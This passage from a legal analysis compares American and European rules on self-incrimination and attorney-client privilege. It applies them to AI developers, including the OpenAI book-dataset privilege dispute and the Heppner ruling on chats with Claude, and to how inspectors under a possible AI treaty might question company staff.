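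In another respect the product manager's right is narrower than in Europe. It protects her from criminal prosecution, and American courts are less willing than the Strasbourg court to treat a fine as criminal when the legislature has called it civil. DB, who stayed silent before the Italian markets regulator, might have had no right to silence in the United States if he had feared only the regulator's fine. The product manager would also have more reason to answer carefully, because knowingly lying to federal investigators about something that matters to their inquiry is a crime, whereas the AI Office can fine only her employer for a false answer.

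### When handing over papers counts as testimony

The Supreme Court once protected the contents of a person's private papers. Lin (2021) argues in *Silence and Nontestimonial Evidence* that the right against self-incrimination historically covered them and that the Court was wrong to abandon that protection. Since *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the contents have had no protection if nobody forced the author to write them. But handing papers over can amount to a statement that they exist, that the person has them, and that they are the ones the government asked for.

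In *Fisher*, tax officials wanted working papers that accountants had prepared and the taxpayers had passed to their lawyers. The officials already knew who had the papers, and the accountants could confirm that they were genuine. The Court said that the papers' existence and location were a "foregone conclusion", so the taxpayers would reveal almost nothing by handing them over.

The result was different in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). Webster Hubbell was in prison for fraud and tax evasion when a prosecutor demanded eleven broad categories of documents, including everything about any source of money he or his family had received since 1993. Hubbell refused. The prosecutor then presented a court order, obtained in advance, that compelled him to comply and gave him immunity, so the government could not use his compelled testimony, or anything derived from it,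 to prosecute him. Hubbell handed over 13,120 pages. The prosecutor studied them and had him charged with new tax and fraud offences.

The government argued that it needed only the papers, not the fact that Hubbell had produced them. Eight of the nine justices rejected this and dismissed the charges. Hubbell had to use his own mind to decide which papers fitted each category. The Court compared this to telling an inquisitor the combination of a safe, rather than handing over a key. The government also argued that any businessman has tax and business records, so their existence was a foregone conclusion. The Court replied that the government had shown no prior knowledge of these particular papers.

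The legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas has compared this case law with *De Legé*. The two tests look alike because both depend on what the authorities knew before they made their demand, but the American test seems harder to satisfy. The Dutch inspector knew of an account and could presume that the bank had issued statements, while the Supreme Court refused to presume that Hubbell had ordinary business records. The cases are not quite parallel, though, because statements for one known account are much easier to predict than the contents of eleven categories.

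The larger difference comes after the person has complied. The majority in *Saunders* did not say whether a ban on using compelled answers extends to the evidence they lead to. In the United States, the ban does extend to that evidence. A prosecutor who charges someone over matters covered by immunised testimony must prove that the evidence came from a wholly independent source. The majority in *Braswell* called this burden heavy and feared that prosecutors could lose evidence they had obtained lawfully.

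A subpoena for "all documents" about the leak would therefore give the product manager a good reason to withhold private notes that the prosecutors only suspected she had. Her case would be weaker if they had an email mentioning the notes. As in Europe, the prosecutors could avoid the problem by getting a warrant and finding the notes themselves. If the notes were on a locked phone, the outcome might depend on the state, because American courts disagree about whether they can compel someone to reveal a passcode.

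None of this helps a developer much with incident reports. A company has no Fifth Amendment right, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Hubbell* that even a person cannot normally use the right to avoid filing a tax return, keeping required records or reporting an accident.

### In-house lawyers after Upjohn

The rule on in-house lawyers comes from *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel, an employee, sent questionnaires to its foreign managers and interviewed them and other staff. The tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

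A lower court had limited legal privilege to the senior managers who would decide how to act on the advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs. It held that the staff's communications were privileged because employees had made them to the company's lawyers, on their superiors' instructions, so that the company could get legal advice. The Court did not consider whether a lawyer on the company's payroll was independent enough, the question that decided *Akzo*. The privilege covered what employees told the lawyers but not the underlying facts, and the government could still question the employees itself.

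The in-house lawyer's memo on the risks of release would therefore probably be privileged in San Francisco, although officials could read it in Paris. Many American courts also consider whether a message's main purpose was legal advice, whereas the EU protects a client's preparatory papers only if they were written exclusively to get such advice. In those American courts, an engineer's summary for the legal department could be privileged even if it also helped the product team. The privilege would belong to the company, though. American lawyers routinely warn employees of this before an internal interview, because the company may later decide to give their accounts to prosecutors.

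### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how much effort it can take to apply these rules to an AI developer. Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI*, recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors who later sued wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted them. If they could show that the infringement was wilful, a court could award up to $150,000 per work.

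OpenAI's explanation changed several times. In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 one of its in-house lawyers testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more. OpenAI then tried to withdraw the March 2024 statement, and eventually said that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

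Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled against OpenAI twice. On 1 October 2025 she ordered it to hand over most of the disputed Slack messages and emails because they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). On 24 November she held that OpenAI had also waived privilege over its communications with lawyers about the deletion because, in her view, it had disclosed one of its reasons for the deletion, kept changing its position, and put its good faith at issue by denying that it had infringed wilfully.

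Judge Sidney Stein set aside the November order on 6 February 2026. He found that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not disclosed anything privileged. He accepted that some of its statements were clumsy and that its counsel had wrongly stopped the witness from giving unprivileged facts, but he did not think this justified taking the privilege away. A company that denies acting wilfully is also not claiming that it believed its conduct was lawful, and OpenAI had promised not to make that claim. It could still lose the privilege if its employees testify that they thought the downloads were legal.

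Both judges rejected the authors' argument that the messages fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications meant to further or conceal a crime. Wang read a sample of the messages in private before deciding.

The Commission could have obtained the same files much more easily. Under *Akzo* it could have read the in-house lawyers' messages without showing that OpenAI had waived privilege. EU privilege would not have covered advice from American outside lawyers unless they were also qualified in Europe. The Commission might still have left that advice alone out of comity, as it did in *Broadcom*. American law let OpenAI's staff consult their legal department in confidence, but it also led to nearly a year of argument about what the company could withhold.

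### Heppner's exchanges with Claude

An American court has also dealt with the question raised in Paris by the product manager's conversation with an AI assistant. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He already had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Anthropic's assistant Claude to write reports on his possible defences. When the FBI searched his home in November, it took about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

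Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege over his exchanges with Claude. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three reasons for rejecting the claim. Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities. And Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

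Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, a separate American rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Judge Rakoff held that it did not apply because the lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert sometimes does. The same idea could help a company whose law firm hires a laboratory to test a filter.

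The last of the three reasons is the least convincing. Heppner's lawyers said he used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. A European court applying the 2007 *Akzo* test for working papers might have been more receptive to that argument, unless it thought he had given up confidentiality by typing his notes into someone else's service.

A business account with stricter confidentiality terms would weaken the second reason but not the first. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) concludes that the reasoning extends to some workplace tools that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

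Other judges need not follow *Heppner*. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* reports that a federal court in Michigan took a different view of work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision. A jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May. According to Kelly (2026), in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal.

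For the hiring assistant, the two legal systems would compare roughly as follows:

| What officials want | AI Office in Paris | Federal authorities in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| The company's reason for not reporting the leak | Company may refuse | Company must answer a valid written demand |
| The product manager's answer on whether she saw the failed test | She may refuse if she risks a criminal-type penalty | She may refuse if she risks prosecution |
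| Company files that she keeps | Company must produce them | She must produce them, but prosecutors can't tell a jury that she did |
| The in-house lawyer's memo | Probably not protected | Protected if it gives legal advice |
| Her conversation with an AI assistant | Probably not protected | Not protected under *Heppner*, but courts disagree |

### How chemical weapons inspectors question staff

A treaty on AI would send the same inspectors to countries with both kinds of rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful precedent because its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites.

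The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lets inspectors interview a facility's personnel to establish relevant facts, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. The state may object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the team puts the question in writing and the state has to reply. If the state refuses to allow an interview or an answer, the inspectors can note the refusal in their report.

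The duty to provide information therefore falls on the state, and a plant engineer who stays silent does not break the treaty. These provisions mention neither self-incrimination nor legal privilege, and such protections are hardly needed as long as nobody punishes the engineer for refusing. If a country's law punished her for it, that country's rules on self-incrimination would apply.

The Convention covers secrets in more detail. In a challenge inspection, which one state can request if it suspects another of cheating, the inspected state may use "managed access". It can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. It must still allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable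 effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. Challenge inspections have been practised, but no state appears ever to have requested one.

Managed access would have to change to suit an AI developer. Chemical inspectors can look at pipes and take samples while the computers are off, but an AI company's computers hold most of what the inspectors came to see. Officials and the company might instead agree that staff will run searches while the inspectors watch, with the results limited to what the treaty covers.

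The United States passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The government must first ask the site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. It may not require anyone to give up constitutional rights related to the Convention as a condition of a contract or benefit. Unless the Convention requires it, inspections may not extend to certain kinds of information, including pricing, personnel and research data. An AI treaty could hardly copy the exclusion for research data, since that data may be the only evidence of a forbidden training run.

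The law also keeps employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies off the inspection teams as far as the treaty allows, so a company has less reason to fear that a chemical weapons inspection will turn into an environmental or safety one. The law does not exclude the FBI, and it does not appear to give the company's staff any special immunity for what they say, so they have only the ordinary Fifth Amendment privilege.

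The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination has a gap in international inspections. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a person cannot invoke it out of fear of prosecution abroad. If a treaty body passed an American engineer's answers to every member state, she might have to answer at home and then be charged in a country she visited, based on what she had said.

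### What an AI treaty would have to settle

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six approaches to verification. Three use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the other three depend on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper's summary mentions neither self-incrimination nor legal privilege. A treaty that lets inspectors question staff will have to address both.

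#### Whether answers can be used to prosecute

If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size and American law made a secret run a crime, an engineer who knew where one was taking place could lawfully refuse to tell inspectors, as long as prosecutors could use her answer against her. The inspectors might then never find the site.

The treaty could require each state to give her immunity. In the United States, a promise not to quote her in court would not be enough. The Supreme Court struck down such a law in 1892 because prosecutors could still use a witness's answers to find other evidence. The immunity would have to cover evidence derived from her answers, and every member state would have to honour it, or she would still have the problem in *Balsys*.

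This would make some people harder to punish. A manager who had organised the secret run might tell the inspectors everything, so that prosecutors would later have to prove that each piece of evidence came from another source. The treaty could limit this by letting inspectors decide whom to compel, and by requiring prosecutors to record what they already know before an interview. It could also let inspectors use every answer to judge whether the *state* had complied. Losing a few convictions seems acceptable for a treaty whose purpose is to find forbidden training runs.

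#### Whose privilege rules apply

If privilege depends on the law of the place being inspected, inspectors could read an in-house lawyer's advice in Paris but perhaps not in San Francisco. Companies would have a reason to move sensitive discussions to their American legal departments, and countries with narrower privilege would complain that inspectors saw more of their companies' files than of their rivals'.

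A single narrow rule modeled on *Akzo* would treat states equally and give inspectors more evidence. But in-house lawyers would have to assume that foreign inspectors might read anything they wrote, and some would stop putting their advice in writing. A single broad rule modeled on *Upjohn* would protect that advice but let companies hide more of their intentions. Negotiators might agree more easily on the broad rule, because governments will be reluctant to let a rival's nationals read legal advice that their own officials could not demand. Negotiators could then exclude from privilege test results and other records that the treaty requires, even if a lawyer had received them.

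*Broadcom* also suggests a less controversial clause. The treaty could provide that a company that hands legal advice to inspectors does so under compulsion and keeps its privilege against everyone else. National legislation would have to give effect to the clause, because otherwise a private opponent in an American court would argue that the company had waived its privilege.

#### Who screens disputed files

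The company can identify privileged documents fastest, because it knows its lawyers' names and can search its own systems. But it also has the most to hide. In American litigation over social media addiction, a judge ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for a document withheld as privileged.

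Officials of the inspected state would be a poor choice to sort the company's legal advice if the state itself might be cheating. A separate team of inspectors would be more independent of the company, but it would have to read the advice, and the company would have to trust the team not to pass any of it to the investigators. American prosecutors use such teams, but courts have sometimes appointed an outsider instead, as a New York judge did in 2018 for files seized from the lawyer Michael Cohen.

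A neutral reader is the fairest of these but takes time, which inspectors may not have. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. In *Heppner*, the prosecutors agreed to set the 31 documents aside until the judge had ruled. Treaty inspectors could similarly put two seals on a copy of the disputed files, one the company's and one their own, and leave it in the country until a neutral lawyer had read it. They would have to finish the visit without those files, so the treaty would also need to set a deadline for the lawyer's decision and give the inspectors a right to return.
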